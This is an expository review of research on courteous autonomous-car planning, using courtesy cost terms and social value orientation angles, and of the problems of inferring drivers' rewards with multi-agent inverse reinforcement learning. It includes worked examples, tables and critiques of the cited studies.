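A planner that maximises only its own car's speed, comfort and safety will make other people brake whenever that saves time. Suppose an autonomous car on a ramp can wait, losing 3 units of reward to delay, or accelerate into a small gap ahead of the through car, losing 1 unit to discomfort. If the planner correctly predicts that the through driver will brake, going ahead is safe and loses less reward than waiting. The through driver loses 4 units by braking, but the car's reward doesn't include that loss.

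In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Liting Sun, Wei Zhan and colleagues argue that self-driving cars have become pushier as planning has improved. Older planners predicted what people would do and kept out of their way, which made the cars timid. Planners that take people's responses into account, such as Sadigh's, began to cut in and to creep forward at junctions. Giving more weight to the car's own safety would only partly help, because cutting in is safe for the car as long as the other driver brakes.

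### Charging the car for inconvenience

Sun, Zhan and colleagues add a courtesy term to the car's cost function:

$$C_R = C_{self} + \lambda_c\,C_{court}, \qquad C_{court} = \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{alt}\}.$$

$C_H$ is the other driver's cost under the car's plan, $C_H^{alt}$ is the lowest cost that driver could have had in some alternative situation, and $\lambda_c$ is the weight on courtesy. In the merge above, the through driver would otherwise have kept going at no cost. The car's cost for merging ahead is now $1 + 4\lambda_c$, so it waits once $\lambda_c$ exceeds 0.5. The car is penalized for leaving the other driver worse off than in the alternative, but gets no reward for leaving them better off. This follows prospect theory, a psychological model in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

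The size of the term depends on the alternative. Sun, Zhan and colleagues tried three:

- The car isn't there.
- The car does whatever helps the other driver most.
- The car carries on as it was.

In an ordinary lane change, all three alternatives give the same result. They differ when a person wants to turn right into the path of a car coming from the left. Suppose that slowing down lowers the person's reward by 4, braking lowers the car's reward by 3, and $\lambda_c = 1$. Under the first two alternatives, the person would have turned at once, so the car would incur a penalty of 4 for going first, and it brakes instead. Under the third, the person would have had to slow down anyway, so the car incurs no penalty for going first and does so. The simulated car behaved this way. Choosing an alternative therefore means deciding who is entitled to go first, and the third entitles the car to keep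 its present speed.

With the second alternative, no plan can bring the person's cost below $C_H^{alt}$, so the maximum with zero never matters. $C_H^{alt}$ is also the same for every plan the car considers, so subtracting it can't change which plan comes out best. The result is the same as adding $\lambda_c$ times the person's whole cost, a formula that Sun, Zhan and colleagues had rejected because they expected it to make the car too cautious.

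They tested the term on a simulated road at one-tenth scale. The other driver was also simulated and always made the best response to the car, which had access to the driver's cost function. When both cars started at 0.85 m/s, the selfish car merged into a small gap and the driver braked. As $\lambda_c$ increased, the car left more room, until the driver didn't need to brake. At 0.9 m/s, the selfish car sped up and cut in, while the courteous one slowed down and merged behind.

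In another simulation, an obstacle blocked the car's lane, and the car had to use the oncoming lane to pass. The selfish car pulled out and forced an oncoming driver to brake, while the courteous car waited. Sun, Zhan and colleagues then added a second vehicle, behind the car, which could also pull out. With a high enough courtesy weight, the car backed up to block that vehicle until the oncoming driver had passed. They admit this may not be practical on a real road. The car was courteous to only one of the two other vehicles, and the formula doesn't specify how to divide courtesy among several people.

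### Whether courtesy helps to predict people

To find out whether human drivers are courteous, Sun, Zhan and colleagues took 153 left lane changes from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80 in California. They used the Laplace approximation to fit two cost functions to 100 of the lane changes, one with the courtesy term and one without, and planned the other 53 with each. The plans made with the courtesy term were closer to what the people had done and left larger gaps for the driver behind.

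A merging driver who leaves room behind may be avoiding a rear-end collision rather than being courteous. The safety feature in the selfish version decays exponentially with distance, like the closeness feature that Wu and colleagues used, so a car approaching fast from further back probably barely affects it. The courtesy term, which counts the following driver's need to brake, could then reflect the merging driver's fear of a collision.

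Adding courtesy also changed the other weights. With the weight on reaching the target lane fixed at 1, the weight on speed fell from 20,800 to 196 and the weight on jerk rose from 580 to 67,000. Both fits used the same drivers, so it is risky to read any one of these weights as a preference.

Even a correct estimate of human courtesy wouldn't determine how courteous a car should be. Sun, Zhan and colleagues suggest that designers might set $\lambda_c$ above the human level, particularly when the car has no passengers.

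### Weighing two rewards with an angle

Psychologists use *social value orientation* (SVO) to describe how much weight a person gives to someone else's outcome relative to their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, brought it into driving as an angle $\varphi$:

$$g_1 = \cos(\varphi)\,r_1 + \sin(\varphi)\,r_2,$$

where $r_1$ is the driver's own reward, $r_2$ is the other driver's, and $g_1$ is what the driver maximises. At 0° the driver is egoistic and counts only $r_1$. At 45° (prosocial) both rewards count equally, and at 90° (altruistic) only the other driver's counts. Negative angles describe competitive drivers, who gain from the other's loss.

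In this example, a through driver has three ways to respond to a merging car. The rewards are invented, and the last three columns show $g_1$ at each angle.

| Through driver | Own reward | Merging driver's reward | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps speed | 5 | 0 | **5** | 3.5 | 0 |
| Eases off | 3 | 4 | 3 | **4.9** | 4 |
| Stops | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | **5** |

The egoistic driver keeps their speed, the prosocial driver eases off, and the altruistic driver stops on the motorway to gain the other driver one more point. Easing off is the best choice at every angle from about 27° to 72°, so seeing a driver ease off narrows the angle only to that range. Egoistic and competitive drivers both do best by keeping their speed, so an observer can't tell them apart from that choice.

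Unlike the courtesy term, this formula includes the other driver's whole reward, whether or not the car affected it. It also reduces the weight on the driver's own comfort and safety as the angle grows. Schwarting and colleagues therefore keep safety limits as separate constraints.

A car can't observe other drivers' angles directly, so Schwarting and colleagues estimate them from motion. They first learn the rewards from NGSIM data with IRL. For each candidate angle, they then predict how the driver would move if everyone nearby were also maximising their own weighted reward. These predictions are Nash equilibria, so no driver has to be the leader. The closer a prediction is to the observed trajectory, the more likely its angle. The car uses the most likely angle to predict the driver's motion over the next few seconds, and repeats the calculation as new observations arrive.

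They tested the predictions on 92 merges from NGSIM. In the baseline model, each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Prediction model | Squared position error relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Others as moving obstacles | 1.000 |
| Game between egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game, best constant angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Game, angle re-estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

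The 25% improvement that Schwarting and colleagues report compares the last row with the first. The improvement over the egoistic game is about a fifth. The table lists squared errors, so a 25% reduction means the typical error falls by only about 13%.

The gain shows that the angle helps predict the next few seconds of driving, but the angle may not measure concern for others. A model that re-estimates any number from recent motion has an advantage over one that doesn't. A better control would re-estimate a selfish preference, such as the driver's preferred speed, just as often. Comparing the two models would show how much of the gain remained.

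In one recorded merge, both drivers' estimated angles were near 0° at two seconds, and the through driver left no usable gap. At five seconds the through driver dropped back, and their estimate became more prosocial. After the other car had merged, the through driver closed the gap and their estimate became egoistic again. Across the dataset, merging drivers were estimated to be significantly more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of.

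Schwarting and colleagues also simulated a merge in which the other driver's true angle was 80°. The estimate was poor while the cars were far apart, quickly reached the true value once they had to interact, and drifted away from it afterwards. In a simulated left turn across traffic, the autonomous car let two egoistic drivers pass, then turned in front of an altruistic one who had slowed down. The simulated drivers followed the model, so these tests can check the calculation but not whether people behave this way.

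### Making the other driver predictable

Both formulas are harder to apply when the car is unsure how the other driver will respond. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, give each possible response a probability and build the car's reward from three parts. *Egoism* is the car's own average reward over the possible responses. *Courtesy* measures how little the car changes the other driver's behaviour, and *confidence* measures how predictable the response is:

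$$R_{court} = e^{-D}, \quad D = \sum_u P_0(u)\log\frac{P_0(u)}{P(u)}, \qquad R_{conf} = e^{\,p_1 - p_2}.$$

$P_0(u)$ is the probability that the other driver would choose response $u$ if the car weren't there, and $P(u)$ is the probability given the car's plan. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The two most likely responses have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$.

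Suppose a driver in a roundabout would hold their speed 90% of the time if nobody were trying to enter. The invented figures below show three plans for a car at the entrance.

| Entering car | Other driver holds speed | Other driver slows | Courtesy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 2.23 |
| Edges forward | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Cuts in | 5% | 95% | 0.09 | 2.46 |

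Cutting in scores highest on confidence because it leaves the other driver almost no choice. Predictability is therefore not always considerate, since a car can achieve it by force. This version of courtesy also ignores how unpleasant a change is. It treats gentle and hard braking the same if the driver would have been equally unlikely to do either.

Wang and colleagues simulated each aim separately in an American roundabout. The courteous car stayed an average of 10.3 metres from the other car and finished the encounter in 4.4 seconds. The egoistic car averaged 8.7 metres and 4.6 seconds, and the confident car averaged 5.7 metres and 5.2 seconds. When the confident car was ahead, it slowed down to block the other car, and when it was behind, it chased the other car so that the driver wouldn't slow down.

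Wang and colleagues then estimated the reward weights of real drivers from the INTERACTION dataset and used them to reproduce the recorded drives. For drivers entering the roundabout, this cut the squared error one second ahead by 19% compared with egoism alone. For drivers already inside, the improvement was 3%, and other starting guesses for the weights gave results up to 11% worse than egoism alone. They also report a 60% improvement in cases where courtesy dominated, but they selected those cases using the same estimated weights, so the model was likely to do well on them.

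### Courtesy to the car behind

Most of these examples involve crossing paths, but a car also affects the driver behind it. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (Ozkan and Ma, 2021) applies the SVO formula to an automated car followed by a human driver. The car's own cost is the squared deviation from its desired gap to the vehicle ahead. The courtesy cost is the squared difference between the follower's speed and the speed limit, because the paper assumes the follower wants to drive at the limit.

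To predict the follower's response, Ozkan and Ma used IRL to learn a cost function from one person's driving in a simulator. The function covers acceleration, speed, and the speed and distance relative to the car ahead. Their courtesy cost uses these learned preferences only to predict the follower's speed, and an engineer chose the one quantity it counts as the follower's interest.

When Ozkan and Ma raised the angle from 0° to 45° in simulation, the follower's average gap fell from 31.6 to 15.3 metres, and the time gap from 2.17 to 1.08 seconds. With lead-car speeds from five NGSIM recordings, the average gap in the whole line of traffic fell by about 4% to 6%. They count shorter gaps as a benefit because more cars fit on the road. They suggest that following drivers might keep closer because they have come to trust the courteous car, but leave this for later research.

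The follower is simulated, so the shorter gap comes from the cost function, not from trust. The gap may also be unwelcome, because the averages imply a speed of about 14 m/s, and a driver who takes a second to react would cover nearly the whole gap before braking. *Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving* (2024) uses the same approach but lets the designer choose other goals for the two vehicles, such as saving fuel.

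In *A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Le and Malikopoulos (2022) make the car's angle depend on the other driver's. They estimate the human's angle from recent motion with maximum-entropy IRL and set the car's angle to 90° minus that estimate. An automated car meeting a driver at 20° uses 70° and tends to give way. If the driver is at 70°, the car uses 20° and goes first. This avoids the stand-off in which both cars wait, but it makes the car more assertive towards considerate drivers, and also towards slow drivers if the estimate mistakes slowness for consideration.

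### Estimating the angle for a neural network

*SocialTraj*, by Zhou, Peng and Ma, uses the angle to predict traffic. It estimates each nearby driver's angle from three seconds of motion with a Bayesian form of IRL, which assigns a probability to every possible angle. The estimate and the autonomous car's own plan then go into a diffusion model, a neural network that refines random noise into a trajectory for the next five seconds.

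On NGSIM, the average position error was 0.28 metres, compared with 0.35 for the best of six other methods. On highD it was 0.24 against 0.31. Zhou, Peng and Ma also tested the system with parts removed.

| Version | Error on NGSIM | Error on highD |
|---|---|---|
| No angle and no plan | 0.41 m | 0.37 m |
| Every driver at 0° | 0.33 m | 0.30 m |
| Every driver at 45° | 0.31 m | 0.28 m |
| Every driver at 90° | 0.36 m | 0.32 m |
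| Estimated angles | 0.28 m | 0.24 m |

Estimating each driver's angle reduces the error by three or four centimetres compared with assuming that everyone is prosocial. The larger gain, about ten centimetres, appears even when every driver is assumed to have the same 45° angle, so it can't come from distinguishing considerate drivers from selfish ones.

### What else could change the angle

An observer can mistake a nervous, selfish driver for a prosocial one. In the SVO table above, keeping speed was worth 5 to the through driver. If this driver fears that the merging car will swerve in, keeping speed may be worth only 2, less than the 3 for easing off, so easing off is the best choice even at 0°. An observer who assumes the usual rewards will estimate an angle between 27° and 72°. The observer could make the same estimate for a driver who drifted below normal speed while looking at a phone.

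The main case study in *SocialTraj* shows how this can happen with real data. A car travelling at 16 m/s merges in front of one travelling at a steady 7 m/s. Both drivers' estimated angles start near 0°. The slower car keeps its speed, but its driver's estimated angle climbs to about 135°, which Zhou, Peng and Ma interpret as strong altruism. Taken literally, 135° means that the driver wants a worse outcome for themselves. But the driver was already going at that speed before the other car began to merge, and heavy traffic would explain the low speed at least as well as altruism. After the merge both cars speed up, yet one angle rises towards 135° and the other falls to about 22°.

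Road signs affect the estimates too. Wang and colleagues found that courtesy was the dominant motive of entering drivers 49% of the time at the roundabout with stop signs at every entrance, and 31% of the time at another American roundabout, which had yield signs. Their reward has no feature for signs, so a full stop that the law requires can raise the estimate of courtesy. At a German roundabout with yield signs, courtesy dominated 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the countries to culture, but they had only 25 pairs of cars from the American roundabout with yield signs and 26 from the German one, and the layouts and traffic may also have differed.

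Timing and right of way also matter. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) scores drivers at left turns, with positive scores for cooperation and negative scores for competition. Drivers going straight scored close to zero, meaning selfish, when they had priority and the turning car yielded. Turning drivers went first mainly when they would reach the crossing point sooner. These patterns seem to reflect a convention about who goes first more than a difference in kindness.

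In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 96 people played 3,456 rounds of a computer game in pairs. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car at a crossing, each using two keys to change speed. Whoever started closer or faster usually went first. In the smoothest rounds, the two players' SVO angles quickly came to total about 90°, which seems to support Le and Malikopoulos's rule.

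However, Yang and colleagues calculate the angles directly from distance travelled and speed. In their formula, the angles add up to exactly 90° whenever one player is as far above the average speed as the other is below it, after scaling for pedestrians and cars. The finding therefore shows that rounds go well when one player speeds up and the other slows down, but not that either player cared about the other.

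*SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that a single angle lumps together selfish drivers, who protect themselves, and reckless ones, who protect nobody. It adds that drivers usually can't see where others want to go, so they can consider only what they can infer, such as others' safety and comfort. *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) partly addresses this by estimating a driver's personal goals separately from their attitude to others.

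Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that observing the same agents in different groups let them reliably tell altruism from the agents' own goals. A nervous driver would slow down for any car, even an empty one, while a considerate driver would respond to how much the other person stood to gain. However, cameras above a short stretch of motorway usually record each driver only once, with one set of neighbours.

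Psychologists also use SVO to mean something more lasting. In *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022) measured 495 people monthly for six months to check what they describe as the central premise of a standard test, that it captures a stable trait. An estimate that goes from egoistic to prosocial and back during one merge describes the driver's behavior at that moment. It can still be useful for prediction, but it would be a poor basis for judging someone's character or setting their insurance premium, a use that Wang and colleagues suggest.

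### Asking the people in the other car

Sun, Zhan and colleagues, Schwarting and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Ozkan and Ma judged their cars by simulated behaviour, similarity to recordings, or both. None report asking people how it felt to drive near one. *SocialTraj* doesn't drive a car. A car that predicts people 25% better could use those predictions to give way more smoothly or to identify people it can pressure into giving way.

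Scarì and colleagues provide the closest evidence. Their participants felt less safe merging beside a version of Sadigh's planner than beside another person. That planner had no courtesy term, so the study gives a reason to add one but doesn't show that it would help. The adaptive car in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* was well received, which is more encouraging, but it followed social norms and didn't use an angle learned from driving data.

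Yang and colleagues tested their rules on people. They asked a language model to play the crossing game while keeping the outcome predictable, complementing the other player's priorities and respecting whoever had the advantage. They then trained a smaller, faster model to copy its decisions. Pairs of one person and this smaller model scored 43% more in total than pairs of people, and the people in the mixed pairs averaged 68 points, more than with any other version. Yang and colleagues didn't report whether the players found the model considerate, and the players controlled the game by keyboard, with no risk of a real collision.

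Researchers could use questions from existing studies to survey drivers who meet the same car with its courtesy weight switched on and off. In *Would you trust a vehicle merging into your lane?* (2023), people experience 12 merges in virtual reality and rate how clear the other vehicle's intention was, how cooperative it was, whether the timing was right, how reasonable the situation was, and how far they trusted the vehicle. *Prosocial Scale* describes a questionnaire, developed with a survey of 318 people, about how prosocial or aggressive a road user seems.

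Passengers may judge a courteous car differently, since its courtesy delays them. *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* describes a survey that showed people videos of two planners and asked them mostly to imagine riding in the car. The questions covered whether they would feel safe, find the car annoying, or worry about what other drivers thought of them.

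## Why interacting drivers make the inference harder

Whether a gap is worth taking depends on what the through driver does next, which the merging driver has to guess. A recording shows what the through driver did but not what the merging driver expected, so an analyst has to make an assumption about that expectation to infer the merging driver's reward.

### What the driver expected

Suppose a driver meets the same merge many times, going 70% of the time and waiting 30%. Waiting is worth 0. Going is worth 2, minus a cost $c$ if the through car keeps its speed instead of making room. If the driver thinks this will happen with probability $p$, going is worth $2 - cp$ on average. Under the maximum-entropy model with $\beta = 1$, the difference in reward equals the logarithm of the odds:

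$$2 - cp = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85, \qquad\text{so}\qquad cp \approx 1.15.$$

The recordings determine only the product of the cost and the expectation. The last column shows how often each inferred driver would go if the through car were certain to keep its speed.

| Expected chance that the other car keeps its speed | Inferred $c$ | Goes when conflict is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.15 | 70% |
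| 30% | 3.8 | 14% |
| 5% | 23 | almost never |

More recordings of the same merge make the 70% more precise but don't help to choose between the rows. The inference is most sensitive to small probabilities. If the driver expected a 10% chance instead of 5%, the inferred penalty halves, and few analysts could tell which the driver had in mind.

One solution is to assume that drivers' expectations are correct and estimate them from how often through cars keep their speed. Equilibrium models do this, because in an equilibrium each driver's plan is the best reply to what the others actually do. The assumption is plausible for commuters on a familiar ramp, but less so for someone meeting an automated car for the first time.

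### Treating other cars as fixed obstacles

A common shortcut is to fit one driver at a time with a single-driver method, taking the recorded movements of the other cars as given, as if the driver had known them in advance. Muench and colleagues point out that Sadigh's and Schwarting's groups both learned drivers' rewards this way, although they then used game-theoretic models to plan or predict.

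The shortcut treats drivers as if they had foresight they lacked. Suppose the true cost is 3.8 and the through car keeps its speed in 30 merges out of 100, but the driver can't tell which 30. The driver then goes in about 70% of merges of either kind. An analyst who treats the through car's movement as known, and fixes the benefit of going at 2, sees the driver go in 70% of the merges where a conflict was coming and infers a cost of 1.15. If the analyst estimates the benefit as well, the inferred cost drops to zero, because the driver went equally often whether or not a conflict was coming. Real drivers can partly see what is coming, so the bias should be smaller in practice.

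Treating the other driver's recorded motion as fixed also removes that driver's reactions. If the merging driver goes and the through driver brakes, the analysis assumes the through driver would have braked whatever the merging driver did. Going then looks safe, and the analyst loses the evidence that the merging driver was willing to make someone brake. If the merging driver waits, the through car keeps a steady speed in the recording, so going appears to lead to a collision. The analyst then attributes the wait to safety, even if the through driver would have made room and the merging driver was being patient.

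In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) analysed a more careful version that holds fixed each other player's policy, meaning the probabilities of that player's actions, instead of the actions themselves. Using the 30% in the example recovers the correct cost of 3.8. They proved that, with this version, the observed behaviour is close to an equilibrium under the learned rewards. In a simulated game where one agent tries to reach a target and another blocks it, either player could gain at most 0.067 points by changing plan, compared with 41.3 for random play.

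However, the method learns only how good each action is against what the other players actually did. In the merge table at the start, the merging driver gets 3 for going and 0 for waiting if the through car yields, and −10 for going if it doesn't. If the through car always yields in the recordings, they show only that the driver prefers 3 to 0, and replacing the −10 with +10 would fit them equally well. So the learned reward could not predict how the driver treats an automated car that never yields. Fu and colleagues make the same point with Chicken, a game in which two drivers approach an intersection and each either swerves or goes straight. Players of Chicken do best by choosing opposite actions, but the method can return a game in which they do best by cooperating.

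### Treating everyone as one planner

The other common shortcut models how agents react to each other but assumes that a single planner controls them all. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled pedestrians' movements as cooperative so that a robot could move among them. Their model covers both discrete choices, such as passing on the left or right, and the natural variation in how people walk. Muench and colleagues describe such models as giving all the agents one "brain", with instant communication, perfect coordination and a shared reward, and consider this too altruistic a picture of people.

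Gonon and Billard (2023) chose a shared reward in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination* because it captures how people's movements complement each other. They learned two versions of a collective cost function from 22 scenes in a shopping mall, then used each to simulate 99 scenes from a university campus. One version produced four collisions and the other none. The recordings contained two, and there would have been 38 if everyone had kept a constant velocity.

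Assuming a single planner leads an analyst to misread selfish driving. In the earlier example, the car on the ramp loses 3 units by waiting and 1 by going ahead, but going ahead makes the through driver brake and lose 4. A selfish driver on the ramp goes. A single planner would wait, because the total loss is 5 if the car goes and 3 if it waits. An analyst who sees the car go and assumes a single planner has to conclude that the through driver loses no more than 2 units by braking, and so mistakes the ramp driver's selfishness for the through driver's tolerance of braking.

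Modeling both drivers as a single planner also makes confusion look like indifference to delay. In the merge table, both drivers hesitating is worth 0 to each, while either orderly merge is worth 4 in total, so a planner that controlled both cars would almost never hesitate. Suppose 20% of recorded merges end in hesitation and the two orderly outcomes share the rest equally. With $\beta = 1$, the shared reward for hesitating has to be $4 - \ln 2 \approx 3.3$ to fit this, which implies that the drivers hardly minded the delay. They did mind it, but they hesitated because neither could tell what the other would do.

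Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, argue that one shared objective works reasonably well in sparse crowds but fails in dense ones. They compared Gonon and Billard's method with a game in which each person has a separate reward. On Speedway, their dataset of dense crowds at a campus intersection, separate rewards cut the average position error by 35%, from 0.40 to 0.26 metres. On five sparser datasets, separate rewards cut the error by 48% to 81%.

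Separate rewards gave better predictions in every test, but their advantage was smallest in the densest crowd, where the argument implies it should be largest. Chandra and colleagues built Speedway's 500 three-person scenes by combining 20 recorded walks, so in many scenes the three people probably never met, which makes Speedway an odd test of interaction. Besides their rewards, the two methods also differ in their features and in how they compute the predicted paths. The results are a good reason to try separate rewards, but they don't show how density affects a shared reward. They also may not carry over to roads, where lanes and priority rules help drivers coordinate.

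### How the problem grows with each car

Without the shortcuts, the analyst has to consider every combination of actions the cars might take. A car that can choose among 11 steering values and 11 accelerations has 121 possible actions at each moment.

| Cars | Joint actions at each moment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 121 |
| 2 | 14,641 |
| 3 | 1,771,561 |
| 4 | 214,358,881 |

Treating the other drivers as obstacles splits the joint problem into four separate problems of 121 actions each, which explains much of the method's appeal. Using features also helps, because a reward with six features has six weights per driver however many cars are present, so the number of unknowns grows slowly as cars are added. The difficult step is computing the behavior that a given set of weights predicts.

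If the reward is instead a table with a separate entry for every situation and joint action, the amount of data needed grows too. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived how many samples are enough for two imperfect players. Leaving out factors for the size of the rewards and the discount, the number grows in proportion to

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,|B|}{\varepsilon^2\,\Delta_{\min}^4},$$

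where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of actions open to each player, $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest action. Each extra player multiplies the total by another set of actions. If the rarest action has a probability of 1% instead of 10%, the bound grows 10,000 times. This matters for traffic because hard braking and swerving are rare but reveal a lot about how drivers value safety. The formula is an upper limit for an algorithm that can sample every situation equally often from a simulator, so a method with a few well-chosen features should need far less.

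### Finding an equilibrium, and choosing one

Predicting a single driver's behaviour means finding the best plan, but when two drivers each have their own reward, each plan has to be the best reply to the other. An obvious way to find such plans is to start from a guess and let both drivers switch to their best replies until neither wants to change. In the merge table this can go on forever. If the merging driver waits and the through driver yields, each would do better by taking the gap, so both switch. They would then collide, so both switch back, and the cycle repeats.

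Better algorithms exist, but Freihaut and Ramponi describe computing even one Nash equilibrium as intractable in general Markov games where the players' interests partly conflict. This is a worst-case result, so a small payoff table is still easy to solve by hand, and a merge between two cars may be manageable. The inverse problem can be harder still. They cite a result by Kuleshov and Schrijvers that recovering players' payoffs is NP-hard when the structure of the game is unknown, so nobody should expect an algorithm that is fast in every case.

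The merge table has three equilibria, including one in which both drivers choose at random, so even a perfect algorithm wouldn't determine what the model predicts. With the same payoffs, a recording of "go, yield" has probability 1 under the "go, yield" equilibrium, 0 under "wait, keep speed", and about 0.17 under the random one. The analyst therefore can't compute the likelihood without specifying which equilibrium the drivers were playing.

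The analyst could also estimate from the data how often drivers settle on each equilibrium. But if merging drivers go first in 70% of recordings, the analyst can fit the recordings perfectly by assuming that "go, yield" applies 70% of the time and "wait, keep speed" the other 30%. Any payoffs that make both outcomes equilibria then fit equally well, so the analyst learns almost nothing from the recordings about what the drivers want.

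Many researchers avoid the problem with a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which imperfect players choose better actions more often but not always. Let $g$ be the probability that the merging driver goes and $y$ the probability that the through driver yields. In the merge table, the equilibrium conditions are

$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(14y-11)}}, \qquad y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(14g-3)}}.$$

Freihaut and Ramponi, and Villin and Dimitrakakis, rely on this equilibrium being unique. In the merge table it is unique only when the drivers are quite erratic. With $\beta = 0.1$ there is one equilibrium, in which the merging driver goes 43% of the time and the through driver yields 57% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ there are three. The merging driver goes 95% of the time in one, 28% in another and almost never in the last. So when drivers are reasonably consistent, adding randomness doesn't remove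 the need to choose an equilibrium.

### What joint behaviour can reveal

Even an analyst who knows exactly how the drivers behave and which equilibrium they are playing may be unable to recover their rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which one can catch alone. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, and so is each hunting a hare. An analyst who sees only the joint stag hunt can infer only that neither hunter would gain by switching to a hare while the other stays with the stag. That is equally consistent with rewards that make the stag the best choice whatever the other hunter does, and with rewards under which one hunting the stag and the other a hare would also be an equilibrium.

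Such errors can lose a player a lot of reward. In the 2025 version of their paper, Freihaut and Ramponi constructed a game in which players who follow the recovered rewards reach an outcome that one of them could improve on by an amount of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 100 steps' worth of reward.

Imperfect players reveal more about their rewards because they take every action at least occasionally. In simple games, Freihaut and Ramponi found that rewards recovered from such players matched the true ones more closely and created no new equilibria in which the players' choices are fixed rather than random. But each player's behaviour still reflects only an average over what the other might do, just as the driver's 70% revealed only $cp$. For two cars with 121 actions each, one driver's reward has 14,641 values in each state,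 but that driver's behaviour supplies only 120 independent numbers.

Freihaut and Ramponi showed that this gap closes if the reward is a sum of two parts, one depending on each player's action, and the data include enough variation. The merge table doesn't meet this condition, since going is 3 better than waiting if the other car yields and 11 worse if it doesn't. The condition is more reasonable over steps of a tenth of a second, because the distance between two cars is then part of the state, and a driver's effort depends only on that driver's own steering and acceleration. Villin and Dimitrakakis make this argument for their own model, and *MA-UITD* (2026), which infers rewards from recorded social behaviour, also puts the interaction into the shared state.

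The variation can come from watching the same driver among different people. Suppose the driver who goes 70% of the time also uses another ramp, where through cars keep their speed 60% of the time instead of 30%, and goes 42.4% of the time there. If $b$ is the benefit of going, the two ramps give

$$b - 0.3c = 0.847, \qquad b - 0.6c = -0.306,$$

so $b = 2$ and $c = 3.8$. This works only if the driver knows how people behave on each ramp.

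Villin and Dimitrakakis proved a general version that includes concern for others. If every agent appears in two groups that are different enough, the data determine exactly how much weight each agent puts on the others' rewards, and each agent's own reward up to a constant. In random three-player games, spreading the same number of demonstrations over four groups instead of one reduced the error in the estimated altruism from 0.35 to 0.02, on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing. But they assume that the agents know each other's rewards, and their defence of this assumption, that the agents are people familiar with one another, doesn't cover strangers on a motorway.

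Different driver costs can still explain the same behavior when steering and acceleration are continuous. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) and *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) study games with linear motion and quadratic costs, the standard approximation for cars near a recorded path. Both describe a set of costs that fit the same Nash equilibrium. The 2026 paper also notes that a game with one of these fitted costs may have other equilibria. In driving simulations, the 2025 method recovered the equilibrium trajectories, so a fit can reproduce the driving without finding the costs that produced it.

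The more positive results cover narrower games. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions for recovering rewards when one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) also recovers the players' degree of rationality, $\beta$, but must assume that the overall size of the reward weights is known, because otherwise $\beta$ and the weights can't be separated. Two merging drivers both lose from a crash, so neither result applies directly to traffic.

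### Which game drivers play

An analyst modeling drivers also has to assume who moves first, and in the merge table the order determines who gets the gap. A wrong assumption can change the inferred motives. Suppose the merging driver led and the through driver yielded to avoid a collision. An analyst who assumes that the through driver led can explain the recording only by concluding that the through driver prefers to let others in.

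In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of who moves first in 11,879 interactions from six real-traffic datasets. They compared each car's speed with the speed expected from the road alone, and recorded when the two first differed by more than 0.3 m/s for at least 0.4 seconds. They classed an interaction as concurrent if both cars' deviations began within 0.4 seconds of each other, and as sequential if one clearly came first. They counted the order as stable if it reversed at most once.

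Depending on the dataset and the type of interaction, 34% to 59% of interactions were concurrent and 34% to 55% were sequential. In most of the rest, only one car changed its speed. The order was stable in 80% to 100% of sequential interactions. The table shows the merges.

| Dataset | Merges | Concurrent | Sequential | Stable order, if sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | 225 | 59% | 37% | 87% |
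| highD | 63 | 44% | 48% | 97% |
| inD | 92 | 54% | 45% | 81% |
| rounD | 258 | 51% | 45% | 96% |
| Waymo | 1,996 | 52% | 41% | 81% |
| nuPlan | 662 | 58% | 34% | 92% |

Li and colleagues conclude that no single game fits all traffic. A game in which drivers choose simultaneously suits concurrent changes, while a leader-follower game suits traffic with a stable order. An analyst who assumes the same game for every merge in a dataset will therefore probably use the wrong one for a large share of them.

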